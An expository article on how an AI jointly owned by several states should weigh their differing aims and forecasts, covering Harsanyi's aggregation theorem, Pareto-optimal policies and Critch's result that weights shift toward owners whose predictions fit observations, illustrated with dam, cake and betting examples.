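# How an AI owned jointly by several nations should weigh their aims: Harsanyi's theorem and Pareto-optimal policies

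## Several states, one AI: the problem and its terms

A jointly owned AI is a system that acts for two or more parties who want different things. The parties may be a couple with a household robot, a group of companies with a shared security system, or several states. If the owners are states and the system is powerful enough to affect their security, they need to agree beforehand on how far it should serve each of them. The economist John Harsanyi gave a partial answer in 1955. He proved that a group whose members agree on the probabilities should, under mild conditions, maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In 2017 computer scientists returned to the question for machines whose owners disagree on the probabilities.

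An owner state is a state that such a system acts for, and the system itself is the joint AI. The technical papers use the terms "players" or "principals" instead of "owners."

### Two nations and the choice between sharing and racing

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. If they do, the system will have to compromise wherever their wishes conflict, whether or not anyone has written down the terms. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each can build its own. Critch fears that separate systems would lead to an arms race in which each nation hurries to develop more powerful military AI and has less time to make sure it is safe.

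This fallback explains why he studied efficiency before fairness. He argued that the question of whose values a joint AI should serve is moot if the AI is never built, and that it won't be built unless each nation prefers it to going alone. If two nations, each on its own scale, rate going alone at 10, a crude compromise at 9 and a better-designed compromise at 12, both will walk away when offered only the crude one, even though an arrangement they both prefer was available. Difficult bargaining has the same effect, since negotiators who see no way to reach a deal tend to give up.

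The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, added another argument when it announced his result in *New paper*. MIRI held that whether a superintelligence (an AI well beyond human ability) is aligned with anyone's values matters far more than whose values they are. That alone would be a strong reason to collaborate. But developers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and those who think it is easy will find the argument least persuasive. This explains the interest in policies that each party would prefer both to a simple compromise and to a race. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a revised version of the paper, gives preventing such races as Critch's primary motive.

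The argument assumes that inefficient terms are an important part of what keeps states from sharing, but neither paper tests this. Distrust or a wish for sole control might keep them from sharing however good the terms were. States could also agree that nobody will build superintelligence for now. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards it. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but held that the situation required practical solutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes joint development by a partnership of allied states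 among its proposals.

### What an owner wants: utility

In this literature, utility is a number that measures how strongly an owner prefers one outcome to another, not an amount of money or pleasure. The standard way of finding it goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls between the other two, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

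Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two options. Second, her preferences are not circular. Third, for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to her. Fourth, a component that two lotteries share does not affect her choice between them.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam moves from 0 to 1 and Cardiff from 1 to 5, Bangkok moves from 0.75 to 4, and the traveller's choices stay the same. Two travellers could both assign the cities 0, 0.75 and 1, even if one's scale runs from torment to bliss and the other's from bad to slightly less bad. A utility of 10 for one state is therefore not comparable to a utility of 10 for another, and adding them requires deciding how much weight to give a unit of each.

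An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Leaving it therefore has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a dry walk without it, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving it would have expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and the walker should leave it. To guide a joint AI, each owner state therefore has to convey how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as how it ranks them.

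### What an owner expects: forecasts

An owner's forecast is its set of probabilities for what the AI will observe and for what the AI's actions will cause. Suppose two states on a river share an AI that runs the dam between them. One state puts the chance of a wet spring at 70 per cent, the other at 40 per cent. They may also disagree about the effects of the AI's actions, such as how much farmland a given release of water would flood.

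The relevant forecast is an owner's prior, the one it holds just before the AI starts. Critch assumes that by then each owner knows the other's forecast, has taken it into account, and still does not wish to change its own. He calls this assumption critical but concedes that it is unrealistic when one owner knows that the other has information it lacks. A state that respects its neighbour's hydrologists would want their data before it settled on a forecast of 40 per cent, and might give up some influence over the dam to get that data.

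### What the AI does: policies, and when a policy is efficient

A policy is a rule that gives the AI's action, or the odds of each action, for every possible history of what the AI has seen and done. "Open the gates if the upstream gauge passes four metres; otherwise keep them shut" is a very short policy for the dam. A realistic one would cover years of readings and releases. Each owner can score a whole policy in advance by multiplying the utility of each possible course of events by the probability its own forecast gives that course under the policy, then adding up the results. In the papers' notation, owner 1's score for policy π is E₁[U₁; π], where U₁ is the owner's utility and the subscript on E shows whose probabilities are used.

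A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives a simple example of an allocation that is not Pareto-optimal. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples. Both would gain if Alice took the two apples and Bob took the two bananas.

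Pareto-optimality is a modest standard. It rules out any policy that could be improved for one nation without making another worse off, but it doesn't determine how the benefits are divided. As Critch points out, a policy that pursues only one nation's aims can meet it, though no one would expect two nations to agree to such a policy.

If outcomes are uncertain, it also matters when the owners do their scoring. A judgement is ex ante if each owner makes it before the AI starts, using its own forecast, and ex post if each makes it afterwards, based on what actually happened. In an example from Gilboa and his co-authors, Ann and Bill have a dollar each and bet on the price of oil. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They agree that Ann gets both dollars if it does and Bill gets both if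 it does not. Ex ante, each expects two thirds of two dollars, about 1.33, which is more than the dollar each started with. Ex post, one of them has two dollars and the other has nothing.

### Choosing the whole policy in advance

Critch and his colleagues want a policy that is Pareto-optimal ex ante, or "as evaluated before the agent has taken any actions" (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*). Choosing a policy at that point differs from choosing each act as it comes, even for the same owners with the same aims.

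Critch and Russell explain the difference with an example. Alice and Bob disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base an important decision on the answer, but they may well bet 100 dollars on it and appoint someone to hold the stakes. The stakeholder must then use the year of birth to decide who gets the money. If Alice and Bob had looked up the answer first and then asked the same person to divide the money fairly, the year would have been irrelevant.

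The same thing happens on a larger scale with a joint AI. Before it starts, many histories are possible, and its owners assign them different probabilities. A state expects to lose little from a concession that applies only in a history it considers unlikely, while a state that considers that history likely may expect to gain a lot. Both can therefore gain, ex ante, by trading concessions across histories. Once the AI has made its observations, only one history remains, and the states can no longer make such trades. An AI that applies a fixed balance between its owners at every step may miss these gains, even if each decision looks sensible at the time.

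Someone must still carry out the plan after one side has learned that it lost. Philosophers often illustrate this problem with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he foresaw that the sirens' song would change what he wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory contrasts a naïve Ulysses, who sails unbound and trusts himself to keep to his course, with a sophisticated one, who plans around his own later choices. In the basic model, the joint AI binds the owners as the rope bound Ulysses, because it follows the agreed policy and they cannot interfere. Critch and Russell leave the case where owners keep some control of the system to future work.

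### Disagreement over aims and disagreement over facts

The same equations describe the fruit trade and the oil bet. Alice's utility is two thirds of her apples plus one third of her bananas, and Ann's expected utility is two thirds of what she gets if oil is expensive plus one third of what she gets if it is not. The trade raises each party's utility from 1 to about 1.33, and the bet does the same for each party's expected utility.

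The two cases differ in what the parties disagree about. Alice and Bob have different tastes, and, as Gilboa and colleagues put it, "tastes cannot be wrong". Ann and Bill have different beliefs about the same thing, and the probability that oil will be expensive cannot be both two thirds and one third. At least one of them is mistaken, and they both want the trade only because of that mistake.

Owner states will usually differ in both their aims and their forecasts. One state on the river may want electricity and the other irrigation, and they may also interpret the climate record differently. The difference in aims is easier to handle, because with a shared forecast Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of every efficient compromise and leaves only the weights to negotiate. Most of the difficulty comes from the difference in forecasts. Harsanyi assumed known probabilities that everyone shares,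 and later theorists found that his reasoning fails without that assumption. When members differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group cannot in general average both, respect every unanimous preference, and still follow the rules of rationality that apply to each member. Proposals for a joint AI differ over which of these requirements to relax.

In the framework that Desai and colleagues call negotiable reinforcement learning, the joint AI uses each owner's own forecast to judge how well an act serves that owner. It shifts weight (the multiplier on an owner's expected utility in the sum that the AI maximizes) towards the owner whose forecast has fitted the observations better. Another proposal keeps the weights fixed and has the AI act on a single forecast that combines the owners' forecasts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, derived a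 rule of this form from the view that society need not endorse a unanimous choice when it rests on contradictory beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends the approach to people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Other rules do not start from a weighted sum. For example, the AI might work out what the parties would all agree to under ideal bargaining conditions, and then act on that agreement. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) tries out this approach with language models.

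## Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

Two arguments conclude that owner states with a shared forecast should have their joint AI maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Harsanyi's argument starts from a group that has consistent preferences of its own, while the argument in the AI papers starts from the range of results a machine could achieve for its owners. Critch and Russell name their formula after Harsanyi, although the two arguments rest on different assumptions.

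### What the theorem requires

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a society should rank its options when their results are uncertain. In the form that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give it, his theorem has three conditions:

1. Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory (the four that von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down).
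2. The group's preferences between the same lotteries satisfy them too.
3. Whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is also indifferent. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be any utilities that represent the individuals' preferences in the von Neumann–Morgenstern way, and let u be one that represents the group's. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every outcome,

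u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The constant b makes no difference to any choice. The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the weights.

A council that decides by majority vote may fail the condition on the group. Three states that vote on pairs of options can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each state's own ranking is consistent. An AI that maximizes a single expected utility always meets the condition. Everyone must also assign the same probabilities to each lottery's outcomes, since the theorem fails when forecasts differ, as Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain.

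Harsanyi was writing about people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that he meant the Pareto condition to exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state". With a joint AI, states take the place of his individuals. The mathematics works for anything whose preferences satisfy the conditions, and Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists both the European Union acting for its member states and an AI acting for a collection of humans among the possible applications. Hänni also warns that some groups may sensibly hold preferences that they do not hold on behalf of any member. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to a single AI that serves many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what people would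 want if they knew more and thought more clearly.)

### When the weights are positive, and when they are unique

Pareto indifference alone is a weak condition. Hänni notes that a group satisfies it even if the group's utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities. Such a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, but otherwise it may want the opposite of what they all want. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) lists zero and negative weights among the main difficulties with the theorem, since the group ignores a person with zero weight and its utility falls as the utility of a person with negative weight rises.

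A stronger Pareto condition solves the problem. If the group must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, then there are weights that are all zero or more. Strong Pareto also requires the group to prefer the first lottery when every member finds it at least as good and at least one member prefers it, and then there are weights that are all positive. Mongin (1994) proved both results for a more general version of the theorem in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. An AI that two states have agreed to build would presumably have to satisfy Strong Pareto, because neither state would want it to reject an option that was better for that state and no worse for the other.

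The weights are unique only if, for each member, there is some pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference. Suppose a third state, C, joins A and B, and its utility always equals the sum of theirs. Then giving each state a weight of 1 has the same effect as giving A and B a weight of 3 each and C a weight of −1, since both rules amount to twice A's utility plus twice B's. Fleurbaey and Mongin use a similar case to show that negative weights can appear even under Strong Pareto. The negative weight doesn't harm C here, because the AI makes the same choices with either set of weights. But the weights in an agreement are a poor guide to influence if some of the owners are close allies. If A and B wanted exactly the same things, they could divide their combined weight in any way without changing what the AI does.

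### Why the group's utility must be a sum

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a joint AI for states A and B can bring about four outcomes, each written as a pair of utilities with A's first. It can serve A fully (10, 0), serve B fully (0, 10), carry out a compromise (7, 7), or stay switched off (0, 0).

One lottery is a fair coin toss between serving A fully and serving B fully. Another gives a five-in-seven chance of the compromise and otherwise leaves the AI off. Each lottery has an expected utility of 5 for A and 5 for B, so both states are indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference the group must be too. If the group's utility for the switched-off AI is 0, then half its utility for serving A plus half its utility for serving B must equal five sevenths of its utility for the compromise. If we write the group's utility for serving A as 10a and for serving B as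 10b, the compromise must be worth 7a + 7b. The group can choose a and b, but it can't give the compromise any extra value for its own sake, for instance because it is fairer.

Hänni's general proof applies the same idea to any finite number of outcomes. Each member's utilities form a vector with one entry for each outcome. If the group's utility vector is not a weighted sum of these vectors and a vector of ones, part of it must be at right angles to all of them. Starting from a lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely, a slight shift of the probabilities in the direction of that part raises the group's expected utility. The probabilities still add up to one because the shift is at right angles to the vector of ones, and no member's expected utility changes because the shift is at right angles to the members' vectors too. The group therefore prefers one lottery to another when all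 its members are indifferent between them, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that shows more clearly where the addition comes from. Their example is about dividing fruit, but it can be told with the two states. One coin toss gives either both states a good result or both their worst. Another decides which state gets its good result while the other gets its worst. Each state has an even chance of its good result either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be too. If the worst result for both counts as 0 for the group, a good result for both must be worth the same as a good result for A alone plus a good result for B alone. When only A's result varies, B's stays the same, so the group's utility for those results must be proportional to A's.

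This proof assumes that any result for one state can occur together with any result for the other. Harsanyi's own proof also relied on this assumption, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report he stated only in 1992. Hänni's proof does not need it. The assumption would often be false for a shared dam, since water that the AI holds back for one state's turbines is not available for the other state's fields.

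### The geometric argument in the AI papers

Critch and Russell assume that the AI can pick a policy at random before it starts and then follow it forever, rather than assuming that the group has preferences. If one policy gives A and B expected utilities of 10 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 10, an AI that picks the first with 30 per cent probability gives them expected utilities of 3 and 7.

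We can plot each policy as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The AI can reach any point on the line segment between two policies by choosing between them at random with the right odds. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this set, since no achievable point is better for one state and at least as good for the other. Because the set is convex, we can draw a straight line through the policy's point that leaves every achievable point either on the line or on the side nearer the origin. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, neither of them negative, for which the weighted sum is constant along the line and smaller on the near side. The Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes

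w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π], where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

This argument assumes less than Harsanyi's theorem and reaches a narrower conclusion. In Harsanyi's theorem, the group uses one set of weights to rank every lottery it might face, whereas the geometric argument finds weights for one efficient policy, given what the AI can do. The geometric argument also allows each owner's expected utility to be based on its own forecast, so it still applies when the forecasts differ. If the owners share a forecast, the two terms combine into the expected value of a single utility, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, and the AI can keep maximizing it with the same weights whatever it observes. Critch and Russell call this formula Harsanyi's.

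They claim that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes such a sum, and they allow a weight to be zero. With a zero weight, the "if" part is false. Suppose an AI can give A and B utilities of either (10, 0) or (10, 3), and it gives B no weight. Both options maximize its sum, but (10, 0) is not Pareto-optimal, because (10, 3) is better for B and no worse for A. Requiring both weights to be positive fixes this. Every Pareto-optimal policy still maximizes some sum with positive weights, as long as the AI has a finite number of basic policies to mix, because the edge of the achievable set then consists of straight segments.

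### What different weights lead the AI to do

If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, serving A fully (10, 0) scores 10w, the compromise (7, 7) scores 7 whatever the weights are, and serving B fully (0, 10) scores 10(1 − w).

| A's weight | What the AI does | Utility for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.7 | serves A fully | (10, 0) |
| between 0.3 and 0.7 | carries out the compromise | (7, 7) |
| below 0.3 | serves B fully | (0, 10) |

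At exactly 0.7 or 0.3, two of the options tie, and so does any lottery between them.

A weight is better understood as part of an exchange rate than as a share of the benefits. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the AI will give up two units of A's utility whenever this brings B more than three. B's benefits need not rise with its weight: B gets nothing if its weight is 0.2, and 7 if its weight is 0.4 or 0.6. Negotiating an increase from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore gain B nothing, while letting the weight fall from 0.31 to 0.29 would lose it everything.

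If the compromise were instead worth only 4 to each state, no weights would lead the AI to choose it, because it would score 4 whatever the weights were, while the better of the two extremes would always score at least 5. The states would lose nothing by this, because a fair coin toss between the extremes is worth 5 to each of them. If the AI could not use lotteries, however, (4, 4) would be Pareto-optimal, and an AI maximizing a weighted sum would still never choose it. So the geometric argument depends on the states being willing to let a coin toss decide who gets everything.

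Even with equal weights (w = 0.5), the AI is indifferent between tossing the coin, serving A fully and serving B fully, since all three score 5. If the states want the coin toss, they must write it into the agreement in addition to the weights.

When the owners share a forecast, the weights should stay the same from one decision to the next. To see why, suppose the AI faces the original menu twice, and each state's utilities from the two decisions add up. Serving A fully the first time is Pareto-optimal on its own, and so is serving B fully the second time. But together these choices give the states (10, 10), while compromising both times would give them (14, 14). Serving A fully requires a weight for A of at least 0.7, and serving B fully requires a weight for A of at most 0.3, so no fixed pair of weights produces both choices.

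### The weights themselves

Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the geometric argument determines what the weights should be. The geometric argument yields a different efficient policy for each range of weights and gives no reason to prefer one to another. Serving A alone is Pareto-optimal in the menu above, even if B has a hundred times as many people. Strong Pareto requires B's weight to be above zero, but a weight of 0.01 satisfies it.

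A weight also has no meaning until the states have fixed the scales of their utilities. If B multiplied all its utilities by ten, the AI would have to divide B's weight by ten, relative to A's, to keep making the same choices. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's theorem and add axioms that determine the scales and the weights together.

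The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem's weights may depend on the particular utilities that the group is combining. This could matter to states, whose aims may change with every election, because an agreement on weights would settle very little if the weights could change whenever the aims did. Mongin showed how to meet the objection. He considered a rule that must rank the options for every possible set of individual utilities, and he added the condition that the ranking of two options may depend only on the individuals' utilities for those two. Under Pareto indifference and the expected-utility conditions, the weights must then be the same for every set of utilities, though the result doesn't determine how large each weight should be.

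### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen disagreed, calling the result "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how to write down a group's preferences but not what is good for people. The economist John Weymark later developed this objection.

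It relies on the fact that the numbers come from choices between lotteries. If state B rates the compromise at 7 out of 10, this means only that B is indifferent between the compromise and a 70 per cent chance of getting everything. We can't tell from the number whether B is cautious or would benefit greatly from the compromise. Weymark added that other numbers would represent the same preferences. If we squared every utility, each state would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but the group's utility would no longer be a weighted sum of the states' numbers. On this view, the group's utility is a weighted sum only because of the scale we chose.

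Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why this matters with an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has none, total well-being is the same, but total utility is about 3.16. A group that adds utilities therefore prefers the equal outcome. Adding utilities here is a form of prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to the worse off, rather than utilitarianism.

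Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by taking up a suggestion of Sen's own. They consider a utilitarian observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding up measures of well-being defined without reference to lotteries. If she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, then by his theorem she must also be maximizing a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's preferences are varied enough and the measures are continuous, the two sums can rank the outcomes the same way only if each person's well-being is a linear function of that person's utility.

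Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. The utilitarian observer is indifferent between well-being of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). If she also maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, the weights must be equal for her to be indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10). But with equal weights she would prefer (5, 5). So either utility is not the square root of well-being, or she has to give up one of Harsanyi's conditions.

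This is a good answer to the complaint that the theorem is unrelated to utilitarianism. It doesn't show that utilitarianism is true, and Fleurbaey and Mongin don't claim it does. They acknowledge that critics have questioned the expected-utility conditions for a group and the Pareto principle under risk. Their result also allows unequal weights, whereas classical utilitarians count everyone equally.

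The philosopher Hilary Greaves offers a different defence of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no settled scale. People could often tell which of two lives was better, but saying that one improvement was twice as large as another had no definite meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with her analogy of a box "twice the size" of another, which could mean twice the volume, side length or face area. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi was proposing one way to make a vague term precise, not confusing utility with some other quantity. He then showed that, on that reading, overall good is a weighted sum of well-being.

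Her argument will not persuade someone who, like Sen, thinks we can judge the size of welfare gains by reflection, without reference to gambles. There are also other ways to measure welfare. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in a better one, and the answers need not match a person's attitude to risk. So the dispute remains open for anyone asking which outcome is morally best.

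### Why agreement needs less than moral truth

Each government negotiating over a joint AI only needs to know whether it prefers one draft agreement to another when the results of both are uncertain. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents exactly those preferences, whether or not it also measures welfare.

Using a measure of welfare instead of the governments' own ratings could even undermine the agreement. Both governments rate the poor compromise at 4, but outside experts might put its benefit to each population at 6, on a scale where full control is worth 10 and no control is worth 0. An AI that used the experts' numbers with equal weights would choose the compromise, which scores 6, over the coin toss, which scores 5. The experts may be right about welfare, but both governments would prefer the coin toss to the policy the AI was carrying out.

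The governments also don't have to agree that a unit of utility is the same benefit in both countries. They can treat the weights as terms of a bargain, much as two traders can agree on a price without comparing how much they each enjoy the goods. Sen's objection would apply again if the governments defended equal weights by saying that they maximize the total welfare of the two peoples, because a government's willingness to gamble doesn't measure how well its people live.

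## Weights that follow accurate prediction

Owner states that share a forecast can agree on fixed weights for their aims and let the AI act on them. If their forecasts differ, fixed weights can commit them to a policy that they all expect to be worse than some alternative. Critch proved in 2017 that a joint AI with a Pareto-optimal policy must instead shift weight toward the owners whose forecasts better fit what it observes. He developed the result further with Russell and Desai, and all three papers illustrate it with an example about a cake.

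### The cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that can give a whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or cut it in half for them to share. Each has a utility of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but they expect different colours. Alice thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of being red and a 10 per cent chance of being green, while Bob thinks the reverse. In Critch's original version they disagree only about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors.

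An even split gives each of them 20 for certain. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by her own forecast, and Bob expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 by his, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, then once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The colour does not affect these scores, so the robot gives the whole cake to Bob if r is below one third, halves it if r is between one third and two thirds, and gives it all to Alice if r is above two thirds.

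Critch and Russell also check the two borderline cases, in which the robot could use the colour to break a tie. At r = 1/3, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob both score 20, so the robot might halve red cakes and give Bob the green ones. But Alice would never get more than half a cake, so she could not expect more than 20. At r = 2/3 the same is true of Bob. Every robot with fixed weights therefore leaves at least one owner expecting less than the 27 that the bet offers. Some of these robots have Pareto-optimal policies, such as giving Bob every cake, since any change would make him worse off. The even split, the obvious compromise, is not Pareto-optimal, because both owners expect more from the bet.

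### What the two outlooks have in common

The general theorem covers an AI that acts many times in a world it can't fully see. Critch represents each owner's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. At each step in a POMDP, the AI receives only an observation that depends on the world's current state. It then takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the new state depend only on the current state and the action.

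For the shared dam, the state of the world might include the snow depth upstream, the soil moisture and the reservoir level. The gauge readings are the observations, and the gate settings are the actions. Each owner's outlook contains probabilities for the initial state, for the readings each state would produce, and for how each gate setting would change the state. It also contains a utility for every complete sequence of states. This utility need not be a sum of rewards for each step, so an owner could care mainly about the worst flood in ten years.

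The two outlooks need to share only the list of possible actions, the list of possible observations and the number of steps. The owners can describe the world in different terms. One state's hydrologists might model the snow in detail while the other's work only from rainfall. Each owner's model only has to give a probability for any series of gauge readings, given any series of gate settings.

The theorem also assumes that the AI remembers everything it has seen and done, that it can choose between policies at random before it starts, and that each owner knows the other's forecast. The model sharply separates the AI from the world it acts on. Critch calls this "highly inappropriate" for a machine that others might copy or simulate, because its copies' choices could then matter as much as its own. He left that problem to later work. The results extend from two owners to any number.

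### The derivation

By the geometric argument, every Pareto-optimal policy π maximizes

w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

for some pair of weights, even when the forecasts differ. But this sum gives a score to a whole policy before the AI starts. It doesn't show how the AI should choose a gate setting on a particular day, after a particular series of readings.

To find that out, Critch combines the two outlooks into one imaginary decision problem. Before the AI starts, someone tosses a biased coin, B, which the AI never sees. The coin lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂. Whichever owner's number comes up, the world works as that owner believes, and that owner's utility is the correct measure of success.

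A policy's expected utility in this imaginary problem is w₁ times what owner 1 expects from it plus w₂ times what owner 2 expects from it, which is the sum above. So a policy that is best for the two owners' weighted sum is also best for a single agent facing the hidden coin. This is useful because the theory of a single agent in a POMDP is well developed, and all of it now applies to an AI with two owners. (The two 2017 papers contain a slip in the formal definition of the imaginary problem, where they multiply the probability of each observation by the coin's probability a second time. Desai and colleagues define it correctly, and the theorem is unaffected.)

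Although the AI can't see the coin, its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence: we multiply the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. After a series of observations, the probability that the coin landed on 1 is therefore proportional to

w₁ × P₁(observations given actions),

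where P₁ is owner 1's forecast. The probability that it landed on 2 is proportional to the same expression for owner 2. "Given actions" here means the probability of the observations if someone had simply set the AI to take those actions. The AI's own choices therefore never count as evidence for either owner. Only the world's responses to them do.

The last step uses a principle due to the mathematician Richard Bellman. If a plan is optimal, then whatever has happened so far, the rest of the plan must be optimal from that point on. We can therefore work backwards from the final step, choosing the best action for each possible history without considering what the AI would have done in any other history. In the coin problem, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility, given the current probabilities for the coin. Leaving out the rescaling, which is the same for every action,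 we get the theorem. After each history, the AI chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(observations given actions) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations given actions) × E₂[U₂],

where E₁[U₁] is now owner 1's expected utility given the history so far, the action under consideration and the rest of the policy. With more owners, the sum has one such term for each. If every owner's forecast ruled out what the AI has observed, all the terms are zero and the theorem allows any action.

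### What the rule does at the dam

Suppose states A and B start with equal weights of 0.5, and A puts the chance of a wet spring at 70 per cent while B puts it at 40 per cent. If the spring is wet, A's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and B's to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which rescale to about 0.64 and 0.36. If the spring is dry, the products are 0.15 and 0.30, so A's weight falls to a third and B's rises to two thirds.

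The AI also continues to use each state's own forecast to judge what that state would gain from an action. When it considers releasing water, it updates both states' models of the river on the readings so far, then estimates the benefit to A with A's model and the benefit to B with B's model, so it never has to decide which model is right.

If the two forecasts are the same, P₁ and P₂ are equal after every history. We can then drop them as a common factor, so the weights keep their initial values and Harsanyi's formula follows as a special case.

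The weights change only when the owners assign different probabilities to the AI's observations, so they can stay fixed even when the owners disagree about other things. Suppose A and B made identical predictions about every gauge reading but disagreed about how much a flood would damage fisheries that the AI cannot observe. Their weights would not change, and the AI would still use each owner's view of the fisheries when serving that owner.

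### How caution limits the bet

In the cake example with equal starting weights, if the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.45 and Bob's to 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake. It likewise gives Bob the whole cake if it is green. Any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet.

Now suppose Alice and Bob disagree less, with Alice giving red a 60 per cent chance and Bob giving it 40 per cent. The weights still shift when the robot sees the cake, but not enough to change what it does.

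| Alice's and Bob's chances of red | Alice's weight after a red cake | Score for giving Alice all | Score for halving | Score for giving Bob all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.9 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.6 | 18 | 20 | 12 |

With the milder forecasts, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour, and both owners prefer this to betting. Each would expect only 0.6 × 30 = 18 from the all-or-nothing bet, less than the 20 they get from sharing. The first half of the cake is worth 20 to each of them and the second half only 10, so an owner who bets one half to win the other could lose twice as much as they could gain. The bet is worth making only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. The AI doesn't need a separate rule against bets its owners would find too risky, because their utilities already reflect their caution.

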